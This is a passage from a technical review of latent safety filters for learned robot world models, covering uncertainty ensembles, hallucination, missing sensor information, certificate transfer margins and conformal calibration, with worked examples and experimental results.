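A harder simulation had a robot arm pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. The world model learned from 3,000 trajectories, and each filter then faced 1,000 random starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
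| Original latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained only on successful runs | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Ensemble, variance of means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| Ensemble, Jensen–Rényi divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The variance version had the fewest failures, but it left 28% of the tasks unfinished. Among the runs that ended in success or failure, it failed in 25%, compared with 22% for the Jensen–Rényi version. Its lower overall failure rate therefore seems to come from leaving more tasks unfinished. The Jensen–Rényi version overrode more than five times as many actions as the original filter, and the arm still failed in one run in five.

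Seo and colleagues tested conservative Q-learning, the method that inspired the conservative barrier, as an alternative that doesn't use an ensemble. It failed in 33% of runs. They argue that the method lowers the values of unfamiliar actions, which distorts the zero level of V that is supposed to mark the edge of the safe set.

They then changed the size, weight and friction of the blocks, and also replaced the controller with one that imitated 200 safe demonstrations. These are the failure rates:

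| Controller and blocks | No filter | Original filter | With ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| First controller, usual blocks | 41% | 30% | 20% |
| First controller, varied blocks | 52% | 49% | 22% |
| Imitation controller, usual blocks | 44% | 51% | 15% |
| Imitation controller, varied blocks | 58% | 62% | 31% |

With the imitation controller, the original filter was worse than no filter. The 3,000 training trajectories had come from the first controller, so the imitation controller probably took the arm to states that the world model predicted badly. In those states, an override may replace the controller's action with a more dangerous one. The ensemble version reduced failures in every row, but it left 28% of the imitation controller's runs unfinished with the usual blocks and 31% with the varied ones.

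Another experiment penalised uncertainty in the controller's objective instead of using a filter. The controller learned from fixed data to maximise its predicted reward minus half the ensemble's disagreement. It failed in 63% of runs with the usual blocks and 95% with the varied ones. Adding the UNISafe filter to the same controller reduced these failure rates to 26% and 36%, respectively. Seo and colleagues conclude that the soft penalty was not enough for safety. The experiment used only one penalty weight, so a larger weight might have worked better, though it could also have made the controller less likely to attempt the task.

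The hardware test used the game Jenga, in which a player removes a block from a tower and places it on top without knocking the tower down. The researchers recorded 720 trajectories: 480 successes, 90 failures and 150 random movements that didn't touch the tower. They then replayed 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down. The tower still fell in 82% of the replays with the original filter, compared with 8% with UNISafe, even though they had given the original filter a higher threshold to compensate for its inflated values.

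This is a large difference on a real robot, but the test was narrow. The tower's arrangement varied only by small shifts in the blocks. The replayed actions also didn't adapt to the filter's corrections, so the test measures how well the filter prevents a collapse, not whether the robot can still finish its move. In separate trials, a person controlled the arm and could tilt and extract blocks while UNISafe prevented erratic movements.

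### When even the backup action is unfamiliar

A filter that rejects an unfamiliar action must substitute a backup action, which may also be unfamiliar. If it is, UNISafe can halt the robot and ask for help. In the Jenga setup, the robot kept working when the target block changed colour, but it halted when the scene looked very different from the training images. Halting is reasonable for an arm beside a tower of blocks, but it would not prevent a crash if a car were already too close to a wall to stop in time.

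Seo and colleagues claim no guarantee for the complete filter. The conformal guarantee covers only the detection of familiar transitions, not errors in the learned value function. They assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbances occur. Their ensemble may not reflect the world model's uncertainty, and its normal distributions suit outcomes that cluster around one value better than outcomes that split, such as a block that may fall left or right. The Bellman equation also averages over random outcomes, so many good results can outweigh a small chance of disaster. And the world model can make poor predictions even in situations it has seen often.

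*When World Models Lie* (2026) addresses errors that can be detected during operation. Its filter compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the next camera image, and uses the recent errors to construct a set of plausible states around each new prediction. It evaluates the action by the lowest V in that set, so it becomes more cautious when the model has been predicting badly, for example on a wet road where the car keeps travelling farther than predicted. However, the errors come from steps the robot has already taken, so if the model is accurate until a crash, they provide little warning that it will predict the crash wrongly.

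### Hallucination in larger world models

A toy car and a few piles of blocks don't show how common such errors are. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a much larger model, with 350 million parameters, on video from 200 simulated tasks that included robot manipulation, walking and arcade games. With ten more tasks held back for testing, their data set contains 427 hours of video. They found three kinds of hallucination:

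- The encoder and decoder replace an unfamiliar scene with a familiar one. For example, the model reconstructed a new maze with the player and goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from the training data.
- The predicted future looks plausible but hardly depends on the action. A filter using such a model could not distinguish braking from accelerating.
- The predicted sequence contains an impossible event. In the game Pong, a ball that had just left the field reappeared in play, much like Seo and colleagues' car.

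Hansen and Wang argue that all three come mainly from gaps in the data. They developed three warning scores that need no labels. The first converts the predicted latent state to an image and back and measures how much it changes. The second measures how unstable the prediction is while the model generates it, and the third compares predictions made from different random seeds. Each score's correlation with the actual prediction error had a magnitude of about 0.8. The scores were also tested on pairs of cases, one where the model ignored the action or predicted worse than a repeated last frame, and one where it did neither. They ranked the two correctly 87% to 94% of the time.

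A simpler measure, the amount of movement in the scene, identified the very poor predictions about as well as the new scores did, with 93% accuracy on the same scale. It identified ignored actions with 80% accuracy. The number of recorded frames for a task did little better than chance (50%), at 53% and 60% respectively. So if coverage is the cause, it must depend on which situations the recordings contain and not just on their length. Hansen and Wang's maps of four tasks support this, since the errors cluster at the edges of the area the recordings cover.

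On ten unfamiliar tasks, the model's reconstructed images had over a hundred times the squared error they had on familiar ones. The researchers' strongest evidence came from adding fifty new trajectories per task, which removed most of this difference only when they retrained the encoder and decoder as well as the transition model. When they retrained the transition model alone, its predictions were much worse than repeating the last frame, because the scenes it received were still wrongly encoded. UNISafe's ensemble would have the same problem, since it also learns from the encoder's latent states.

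*MEND* (2026) reports that hallucinations become more concentrated in particular parts of the image as they grow. Its method finds those parts and moves them towards states it classes as valid, or saves the faulty predictions for later retraining. Such a correction helps a safety filter only if it restores the real outcome. In the wall example, the parked car is a valid scene but not the real result of hitting a wall at speed.

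Hansen and Wang did not test a safety filter, and they leave open whether their findings hold for real robots or for models with billions of parameters. Their method for collecting new data is also hard to transfer to physical robots. It generates candidate action sequences, scores them by how strongly the model is likely to hallucinate, and carries out the highest-scoring one. This quickly fills gaps in the data in a simulator, but a physical robot would be deliberately taking the actions whose consequences the model is least able to predict.

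## Safety information that the latent state leaves out

When a world model wrongly predicts that a car will jump past an obstacle, the next camera image can expose the error. But a filter can approve a dangerous action even when all its latent predictions are correct. This can happen when the encoder gives a safe and an unsafe physical state the same latent state, as with the photograph that doesn't show the car's speed. A second photograph would reveal the speed, but more photographs may not reveal other quantities, such as temperature.

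Engineers who choose state variables by hand know which ones they can't measure directly. If temperature is one of them, they can still include it and keep an estimate with an error range. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) point out in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* that a learned latent state may have no such variable. The filter then can't represent uncertainty about the temperature.

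### Hot wax and an opaque bottle

Kim and colleagues describe two kinds of missing information. In an estimation gap, the observations don't show whether the system is violating the constraint now. In a prediction gap, the observations show a violation once it happens but aren't enough to predict it reliably.

An experiment on estimation gaps used a robot arm to hold a pan of wax on a hotplate, with the constraint that the wax must not exceed 72°C. One latent safety filter was trained on colour images and another on colour and infrared images. Both world models learned from 180 recordings of a person moving the pan up and down, and the infrared camera supplied the failure labels. The controller always left the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to lift it. The filter with infrared did so in all 20 trials, but the colour-only filter let the wax overheat in 17 of 20 (85%). Twenty trials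 are too few to estimate the rates precisely, but the 95% confidence intervals for the share of successful lifts are far apart, at 80–100% with infrared and 4–39% without.

The colour-only filter overrode the controller, on average well before the wax reached the limit, but its backup policy usually left the pan on the heat and let the wax burn. The world model's false predictions of violations may explain this. In a test of predictions 16 steps ahead, the colour-only model wrongly predicted a violation in 14.9% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the model with infrared. Their false-safe error rates were similar, at 1.8% and 2.0%. In one recording of the arm lifting the pan, the colour-only model predicted the changing view correctly but also predicted that the wax would overheat. If the model predicts failure whether the arm lifts the pan or leaves it, training gives the backup policy no reason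 to lift.

In a simulation, a vehicle heats up while it is inside a hot disk, but the colour image shows the damage only after the vehicle has left. The filter with infrared accelerated the vehicle out of the disk before it overheated. The colour-only filter kept the vehicle inside, where it overheated, because failures in its training data appeared only when a vehicle left the disk.

The experiment on prediction gaps used an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. One model used only colour camera images, which could show spilled grains but not the bottle's contents. A second model also used a touch sensor on the gripper's finger, which gave some information about the contents. Both models learned from 650 recordings, half of them with an empty bottle. Kim and colleagues then had the arm tip out a filled bottle 50 times and recorded the spill probability each model predicted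 just beforehand. The colour-only model predicted a probability below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill, while the model with touch did so for only one.

Missing information may not fully explain the low predictions. If people tilted full and empty bottles in the same ways during recording, a model that couldn't tell them apart should predict about a 50% chance of a spill for any tilt that would empty a full bottle. Many of the colour-only predictions were much lower, so the model was apparently also overconfident that nothing would spill.

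### How much an observation reveals about safety

Kim and colleagues propose a test for estimation gaps based on mutual information, which measures how much an observation X reduces the uncertainty about a safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

H(Y) is the entropy of the label before anyone sees the observation, and H(Y | X) is the entropy that remains afterwards. The remaining entropy is hard to compute directly, so they train a simple linear classifier on the encoder's output and use its average prediction loss instead. That loss can't be lower than the true remaining entropy, apart from sampling error, so the result is a lower bound on the mutual information. Dividing by H(Y) gives the share of the uncertainty that the observation removes:

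| Task and input | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour | 87.0% | 62.6% | 22.1% |
| Wax, infrared | 96.9% | 98.3% | 80.1% |
| Wax, both | 97.9% | 98.8% | 85.3% |
| Rice, colour | 99.4% | 98.8% | 96.2% |
| Rice, touch | 83.8% | 68.7% | 22.1% |
| Rice, both | 99.5% | 98.8% | 96.8% |

For wax seen in colour, accuracy is 87% but balanced accuracy is only 63%, where guessing would score 50%. The two figures can differ this much when most states are safe. If 85 out of 100 states are safe, a classifier that always answers "safe" is right 85% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50% and it removes no uncertainty about whether a state is safe.

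A low score doesn't prove the information is missing, because a more flexible classifier might find it. The wax results also come from only 40 recordings, a tenth of which were used for the final evaluation.

The test doesn't detect prediction gaps. Colour images score 96% on the rice task because they clearly show whether rice has already spilled. To check for prediction gaps, Kim and colleagues run the world model 16 steps ahead and compare the predicted labels with the real ones. Even on this check, the overall scores were almost equal, with an F1 of 0.988 for colour alone and 0.991 with touch. But when the two models disagreed, the one with touch was right about 75% of the time. An engineer who looked only at the overall score would have missed the problem that the 50 spills revealed.

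### Repairs and what they cost

Kim and colleagues found that adding the missing sensor can help repair an estimation gap even if the robot has that sensor only during training. They trained another world model to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared images from colour images alone. With the resulting filter, which used only the colour camera, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

The model's colour images were no more informative than before, with a mutual-information score of 15%, but its F1 score for predictions 16 steps ahead rose from 0.899 to 0.943. The model that also received infrared images scored 0.986. A plausible explanation for the improvement is that the colour-only model learned how lifting the pan affects the temperature, which is useful even when the exact temperature is unknown. The experiment can't show whether the improvement came from the latent states or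 from the predicted dynamics.

The filter that had infrared only in training still couldn't judge when to act, and it often lifted the pan long before this was necessary. On the infrared camera's brightness scale, where 0.75 marks a failure, it lifted the pan at 0.522 on average (standard deviation 0.208), while the filter with an infrared camera lifted it at 0.695 on average (standard deviation 0.073).

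For the prediction gap, the researchers left the world model unchanged and used conformal calibration to set a stricter threshold. They used the 50 recorded spills to limit the share of spills the filter would let through to 12%. This required the colour-only filter to refuse any action sequence with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, while the filter with touch could accept anything below 24%. They then ran 50 new trials with a filled bottle and 50 with an empty one:

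| Filter | Poured from filled bottle | Poured from empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 14% | 18% |
| Colour and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both filters came close to the 12% limit. But the colour-only filter couldn't distinguish an empty bottle from a full one, so it blocked pours from the empty bottle almost as often. Calibration made it about as safe as the other filter, but it blocked 82% of harmless pours instead of 40%.

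### A failure that leaves no trace

Calibration can't always rescue a filter. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct a system in which no function of the latent state can certify safety. It has two state variables and an action u:

dx₁/dt = u + c·x₂
dx₂/dt = b·x₁ − a·x₂

The encoder keeps only x₁, so the latent state is z = x₁. The system is safe while h = 1 − x₁ − ℓ·x₂ is at least zero, where ℓ is a positive constant. Suppose c = 0, so x₂ never influences x₁, and a = −1, so x₂ grows by itself. Suppose also that ℓ = 0.5 and the action stays at zero.

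Start two copies of this system with x₁ = 0. In one copy x₂ also starts at zero, so nothing ever changes and h stays at 1. In the other copy x₂ starts at 0.1 and grows as 0.1·eᵗ, which gives

h = 1 − 0.05·eᵗ.

This copy becomes unsafe after three seconds, and after five seconds h is about −6.4. Both copies have the same latent state, z = 0, throughout.

A latent model that predicts dz/dt = u is correct for both copies. The function 1 − z also satisfies the barrier condition on the latent states and stays at 1, so a filter based on it approves both copies. A monitor that uses only latent states and actions can't distinguish the copies, because their histories are identical and it must produce the same output for both. UNISafe's ensemble and the error checks in *When World Models Lie* can't distinguish them either, since the predictions are always right. A stricter threshold would reject the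 safe copy along with the unsafe one.

The impossibility depends on three properties of x₂: it leaves no trace in the latent state, it grows, and the harm it does has no limit. Mootz and colleagues show that changing any one of these can make a certificate or a monitor possible:

- If c is not zero, x₂ affects the motion of x₁, and a monitor can calculate x₂ = (dz/dt − u)/c. The calculation becomes sensitive to noise when c is small. With c = 0.01, an error of only 0.001 in dz/dt causes an error of 0.1 in x₂, which is as large as the initial difference between the two copies.
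- If a is positive and x₁ is bounded, x₂ stays within a limited range, and a fixed safety margin can allow for it.
- If the harm from x₂ levels off, for example because h contains 0.5·tanh(x₂) instead of 0.5·x₂, it can never lower h by more than 0.5. Keeping x₁ at or below 0.5 is then safe whatever x₂ does.

They also give a more physical example, a cart that balances a pole on a track extending 2 m to either side of the centre. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and angular velocity but discards the cart's position and speed. In the frictionless model, the pole's motion depends on the force applied to the cart but not on the cart's position, so discarding the position does not reduce prediction accuracy. In two simulated runs, the pole started at the same angle, but one cart was at rest in the centre and the other was 1.5 m from it, moving at 0.5 m/s. The latent histories were identical,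 but the carts ran off opposite ends of the track, one after 9.0 seconds and the other after 1.8.

### When a latent certificate carries over

An encoder always discards some information, much of it harmless. In *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) work out when a barrier function on latent states also keeps the physical system safe. They count a latent state as safe only if no unsafe physical state maps to it. This rule prevents the encoder from causing an unsafe state to be classed as safe, but it can lead to needless refusals. In the two-variable example, the rule leaves no safe latent states, because for any value of x₁ there is some x₂ that makes the system unsafe.

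The latent model must also be accurate enough. Let γ be the largest difference, over the whole region of interest, between how fast the latent state really changes and how fast the model predicts it will change. If the barrier function h has a slope of at most L, this error can make h fall faster than planned by at most Lγ. The barrier condition then weakens to

dh/dt ≥ −αh − Lγ.

The right-hand side is zero at h = −Lγ/α, so h can't fall below that value if it starts above it. The engineer must therefore keep a margin of Lγ/α between the barrier's edge and the unsafe states.

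In one of Lutkus and colleagues' simulations, two cars had to stay at least 4.5 units apart. The latent state contained their relative position and the controlled car's heading, three numbers instead of the full six. The model left out a disturbance of up to 1 unit per second. With L = 1 and α = 2, the required margin was 0.5, so the researchers designed the barrier to keep the cars 5 units apart. The controlled car reached its goal without coming closer than 4.5 units, even though the disturbance always pushed the cars together. The researchers designed this encoder by hand and kept everything the distance depends on, but a learned encoder may not keep all of that information.

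Mootz and colleagues therefore add a second margin for differences in safety among physical states with the same latent state. They pick one reference state for each latent value z and define D(z) as the largest amount by which the true safety of any reachable state with that latent value falls below the reference. The latent barrier must never exceed the true safety of the reference state. The transfer bound is then

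true safety ≥ latent barrier − D(z) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D_max),

where D_max is the largest D(z) over all reachable latent values. Since the last expression is usually negative, the bound alone doesn't keep the system safe. The engineer has to subtract both margins from the barrier and check that the shifted function still satisfies the barrier condition.

The two-variable system shows why the second margin matters. Suppose a is now positive, b is 1, x₁ stays at 0.5, and x₂ starts between −0.5 and 0.8. The latent model is exact, so the first margin is zero, and the latent barrier 1 − x₁ is always 0.5. With a = 0.8, x₂ never exceeds 0.8 and the true safety never falls below 0.1. With a = 0.5, x₂ can approach 1 and the true safety can approach zero. With a = 0.25, x₂ can approach 2 and the true safety can approach −0.5. The second margin is finite in each case, but at a = 0.25 it is larger than the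 barrier value of 0.5.

For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues give a condition that determines whether the second margin is finite. Every hidden part of the state that never affects the latent state must either die away by itself or have no effect on safety. If so, any barrier that meets the bound's other requirements carries over with a finite margin; otherwise, no continuous barrier carries over with one. The result assumes that the part of the state visible through the encoder stays bounded, and it excludes hidden parts on the borderline between growth and decay.

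An engineer can check this condition before training a barrier or a controller, but the check requires the system's equations and a formula for safety, which nobody has for a bag of sweets. For nonlinear systems, the paper proves that a finite margin exists if the hidden variables always converge and the outside influences on them are bounded. These requirements are sufficient but not necessary.

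### Prediction error doesn't reveal the loss

Mootz and colleagues trained 60 small encoders for the cart and pole to test whether the margins distinguish good encoders from bad ones. For half of them, they added a training term that required the latent state to contain the cart's position. The estimated prediction error γ averaged 0.96 for the plain encoders and 1.29 for those with the extra term, so choosing the group with the lower γ would have meant choosing the wrong one.

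The median estimated variation in safety among states with the same latent value was 0.80 for the plain encoders and 0.03 for those with the extra term, on a scale where safety is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at its ends. After subtracting both margins, the researchers found a usable safe region for 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra term and for none of the 29 plain encoders they could evaluate. They had excluded one plain encoder whose controller drove the cart off the track. In that run, the latent barrier's value was still 0.26 when the cart reached the edge.

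The other 29 plain encoders led to no such accident, so the lack of a usable bound doesn't mean that failure is likely. The estimates came from sampled runs, and the encoders took the true physical state as input rather than camera images.

Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* how training can discard important information without increasing the loss. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is a world model that learns to predict the next latent state instead of the next image. An encoder could make this prediction trivial by giving every image the same latent state, so training includes a second loss term that keeps the latent states spread out. In the version Toso and colleagues study, this term pushes the latent states towards a standard normal distribution.

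They prove that both terms of the loss can reach their minimum while the encoder discards every unstable mode, meaning every direction in which small deviations grow unless the controller corrects them. For example, a linear system may have some variables that settle down by themselves and evolve independently of the unstable ones. An encoder that keeps only these stable variables can predict them exactly, and if they are normally distributed, it can rescale them to the required spread. The loss is then as low as possible, but no controller that relies on the latent state can stabilise the system. The discarded variables are hidden and they grow, two of the three properties that made certification impossible in the two-variable example.

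To fix this, Toso and colleagues train another network to reconstruct the actions taken during a short sequence from its first and last latent states, which requires the encoder to preserve the effects of those actions. They prove for linear systems that if the reconstruction is exact and the recorded actions are varied enough, the encoder keeps every direction that the actions can reach within the sequence.

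In a simulation of the cart and pole, a linear controller designed from the latent model succeeded in none of ten trials with the standard training and in all ten with action reconstruction. This controller depends on accurate predictions near the upright position. The encoder received the cart's and pole's true positions and velocities along with the images, so missing observations didn't cause the failures. However, two planners that optimise whole sequences of actions succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials even with the standard training, so the latent states must have retained some useful information about the unstable motion. The proof shows that training can discard all of this information, but the loss in the experiment was less severe.

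The repair also has to include the encoder itself. When Toso and colleagues kept a ready-made image encoder fixed and trained only the layers after it, the result depended on the encoder. With iBOT, adding action reconstruction produced a linear controller that succeeded in every trial, but with DINOv2, no version of the training produced one. They conclude that later layers can't recover information that the fixed encoder has discarded.

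### A block in a maze

A world model's latent state can leave out information about an obstacle even when the model is trained to reconstruct actions. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) used such a model to steer a simulated ball through a U-shaped maze, with a block at a random position in each episode. The encoder received the ball's position and velocity, plus two camera images, but only the images showed the block. The filter checked each action, a short series of pushes, and braked the ball if it rejected the action. An action counted as a hazard if the ball would touch a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards.

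The study compared three filters that used the safety labels in different ways. The first used a classifier on the planner's latent state, which the world model had learned without safety labels. The second used the latent state of a world model trained with the labels as an additional objective. The third used a separate encoder, trained only for the safety task and placed beside the unchanged world model. All three were calibrated to accept about 2% of hazards.

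Six hundred pairs of scenes tested whether each latent state contained information about the block. The ball, goal and action were the same in both scenes of a pair, but the block's position made the action hazardous in one and safe in the other. A filter separated a pair if it refused the action in the hazardous scene and accepted it in the safe one.

| Result | Planner's latent state | World model trained with labels | Separate safety encoder |
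|---|---|---|---|
| Scene pairs separated | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |

The planner's latent state was practically identical for the two scenes in each pair. Its filter rejected the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. The block was clearly visible in the images, so the encoder had discarded it. This may be because pushing the ball doesn't move the block, so keeping it would have helped little in predicting the next latent state or reconstructing the actions. Adding the safety labels to the world model's training helped only a little, though the researchers tried only one weight for the labels.

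The filter on the planner's latent state accepted only 1.8% of all hazards but 15.3% of those caused by the block. This group's high error rate is not visible in the overall average.

Mootz and colleagues group similar recorded latent states and actions to predict how many needless refusals a latent state will cause. They then measure the share of safe cases that fall into the same group as a hazard. A filter that gives one answer per group must refuse all these safe cases to avoid accepting any recorded hazard. The share was 96–97% for the planner's latent state, 94–96% for the world model trained with labels, and 44–46% for the safety encoder. This measure requires only logged outcomes, whereas D(z) requires the true physical state. The share depends on group size, but the safety encoder had the lowest share at all three sizes tested.

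Without a filter, the planner got the ball to 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. The filter on the planner's latent state reduced these rates to 1% and 3%, but the ball then reached only 39% of the reachable goals. With the safety encoder, the ball again reached 72% of them, and block contacts occurred in 1% of episodes. Wall contacts occurred in 6%, more than with either of the other two filters.

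These results come from one simulated environment and one world model, and two of the three latent states come from a single training run each. The calibration data consisted of random actions, so the 2% limit doesn't formally apply to actions chosen by a planner.

A separate safety encoder can recover information that the world model discards only if the sensors captured it. The block was visible in the images, but an ordinary colour camera can't measure the temperature of wax. The encoder also needs labels for the relevant failures. It kept the block because the training data marked collisions as hazards, but those labels wouldn't train it to keep an object whose danger nobody had labelled.

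## When calibration and uncertainty monitors miss the error

In the maze experiment, conformal calibration limited each filter to accepting about 2% of hazards, yet the filter on the planner's latent state accepted 15% of the hazards caused by the block. The calibration had worked as intended, because a conformal guarantee limits only the average acceptance rate. Designers can also add monitors that look for errors while the robot runs, but some gave no alarm during the kind of error they were meant to detect.

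### What the average leaves open

Suppose one hazard in 50 is a child on the road and the rest are parked cars. A filter that misses every child but stops for every parked car has a miss rate of 2%. An engineer could calibrate separately for each type of hazard, but would have to know the types in advance and have enough examples of each. A 2% limit for children alone requires at least 49 recorded cases. The miss rate is also averaged over states, so a filter can be wrong every time in one corner of a maze and still meet its limit if the robot rarely goes there.

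The usual guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, point out that it assumes fresh calibration data for every new case, while in practice engineers collect one set and reuse it. The true miss rate then depends partly on which set they happened to collect. With the 99 unsafe actions and the 5% limit from the earlier example, about one calibration set in ten would leave the filter with a true miss rate above 8%. Binny and Dixit therefore use a stricter guarantee that holds for a single set at a chosen confidence level.

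A limit on the miss rate for each action also allows a higher chance of a miss over a whole drive. If a controller proposes 50 hazardous actions and the misses are independent, a filter with a 2% miss rate has a 64% chance of accepting at least one. Calibration can cover a whole drive if the engineer treats each drive as one case and scores it by its worst moment, but then a recording with hundreds of actions provides only one calibration case.

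### Margins that change the behaviour they were measured on

These guarantees require new cases to come from the same source as the calibration cases. A filter can break this condition by intervening, because its corrections take the robot to states that did not appear in the calibration runs.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) shows how a calibrated safety margin can fail. The method it examines measures a learned dynamics model's error on calibration runs, picks a margin that covers the error in most of them, and adds that margin to the barrier condition. But the margin changes the filter's actions, and the model may be less accurate for the new actions, so the margin may be too small.

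The counterexample has one state variable x, which must not fall below zero. In the model, a positive control u raises x at the rate u, but in reality it lowers x at the rate (1 + x)u. Every calibration run applies the same small negative control, so x rises and no run is unsafe.

Suppose each run lasts one second and starts with x anywhere between 0 and 1, the control is −0.1, and the barrier constant is 1. A margin of 0.31 covers the model's error in 90% of these runs. With this margin, the barrier condition at x = 0 requires a control of at least +0.31. At that control, the model's error is 0.62, twice the margin, so x falls below zero. If the controller keeps proposing −0.1, which would have been safe without the filter, the filter's corrections cause a failure within one second in about 21% of runs.

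A model that gets the direction of a control wrong is an extreme case, but the circular dependence also arises in traffic. Binny and Dixit study a vehicle that predicts the movements of others and keeps a calibrated distance from them. Once it keeps more distance, the others react by moving differently than they did in the calibration data. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes the same "chicken-and-egg" problem for a car and a pedestrian.

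One remedy is to recalibrate repeatedly. Binny and Dixit collect new data with the updated controller, recompute the distances, and repeat until the distances stop changing. They prove that this converges if changing the distances alters everyone's behaviour only a little and the altered behaviour in turn changes the distances only a little. In simulations with two and three agents, their method raised success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also want the guarantee to hold during the updates, so they add an allowance for the largest increase in model error that each update could cause.

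Another remedy is to leave the filter unchanged and test the complete system. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) runs the controller and filter together from randomly chosen starts and counts the failures. If 100 runs produce none, its formula gives 95% confidence that at least 97% of runs are safe. The test captures the filter's full effect on the trajectories, but the guarantee covers only starts and conditions like those tested. An engineer would also need a trustworthy simulator or a robot that can fail without serious consequences.

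### Adjusting the margin during operation

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the requirement of exchangeability and correct the margin after every prediction. Their method keeps a working miss rate pₜ, which starts at or near the target p. At each step it sets the margin so that a share pₜ of past errors would have exceeded it. Then it observes the new error and updates

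pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + λ(p − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and λ is a step size. A miss lowers the working rate and so widens the margin, while each success narrows it slightly.

Suppose a car has recorded 99 prediction errors, spread evenly from 1 to 99 cm, and then reaches a wet road where every error is 93.5 cm. The target is 20% and λ is 0.05. If the list of past errors stays fixed for simplicity, the method runs as follows:

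| Step | Working miss rate | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80 cm | Miss |
| 2 | 16% | 84 cm | Miss |
| 3 | 12% | 88 cm | Miss |
| 4 | 8% | 92 cm | Miss |
| 5 | 4% | 96 cm | Covered |
| 6 | 5% | 95 cm | Covered |
| 7 | 6% | 94 cm | Covered |
| 8 | 7% | 93 cm | Miss |
| 9 | 3% | 97 cm | Covered |

From then on, every fifth step is a miss, which matches the target rate of 20%. But the first four misses come in a row, just after the road changes. The later ones happen because the rule keeps narrowing the margin until it again fails to cover the error, which never changes.

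Gibbs and Candès prove that after T steps the average miss rate differs from the target by at most

(max{p₁, 1 − p₁} + λ) / (Tλ).

With the numbers above, this is 0.85/(0.05T). After 1,000 steps, or just over a minute at 15 checks a second, the average miss rate can't exceed 21.7%. After 100 steps it could be as high as 37%, and for the first 21 steps the bound allows a miss at every step.

The bound holds however the environment changes, because its proof requires no assumptions about the data. If misses push the working rate below zero, the margin becomes infinite and no more misses can occur until the rate recovers. The bound would hold even if the predictions were random numbers, so it is not evidence that they are accurate.

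This suits the application that Gibbs and Candès tested, forecasting how strongly share prices fluctuate, because a forecaster can make up for a bad week later. Their forecasts stayed close to the target over two-year windows, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed margin failed. It doesn't suit driving, where later accuracy can't undo a crash. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), also bounds the miss rate over shorter periods, though the bound depends on how fast conditions change.

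### A threshold that follows the value function's errors

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies this rule to a latent safety filter, in a method called ACoFi (adaptive conformal filtering). Before each action, the filter computes Q, the learned safety value of taking that action and then acting as safely as possible. After the action, it encodes the new camera image and uses the Bellman equation to compute a second estimate, R, the target the value function was trained to match. If Q was higher than R, the filter had overrated the action, and the difference counts as the error. The adaptive rule uses past errors to set a safety margin, and the filter switches to the backup policy unless Q exceeds its usual threshold by at least this margin.

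Huriot and colleagues compared the filter with a fixed-threshold version in two simulations. In the first, a car had to steer around two obstacles, with random changes to its speed or steering that were absent from training. In the second, called CarGoal, a vehicle had to reach goals among fixed and movable obstacles. The table gives the average number of steps per run on which the learned safety value was below the required level. Runs lasted about 600 steps in the first simulation and 1,000 in CarGoal.

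| Test | No filter | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, as in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Car, speed varied | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Car, steering varied | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Car, both varied | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| CarGoal | 287.2 | 140.1 | 19.9 |

The car reached its goal every time with each method. In CarGoal, the vehicle reached 5.9 goals per run without a filter, 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with ACoFi. Those ACoFi figures are for a target miss rate of 10%. With ACoFi at a 40% target, the vehicle reached 1.3 goals and spent 44 steps below the required level, both better than with the fixed threshold.

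These are clear improvements, but the learned value function was also the measure of success. The table doesn't count collisions, and the guarantee is also based on the learned value, limiting how often it falls below a predicted bound. Huriot and colleagues argue that errors in this value can be assumed to correlate with changes in actual safety. They also state that the method doesn't certify the backup policy.

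### A car that moves faster than its model predicts

In September 2026, John Cao and Somil Bansal published a case where that assumption fails. In their paper, *When World Models Lie*, a simulated car drives through a slippery zone where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. The world model had learned from 1,500 trajectories without such a zone, so it predicted too little movement at every step.

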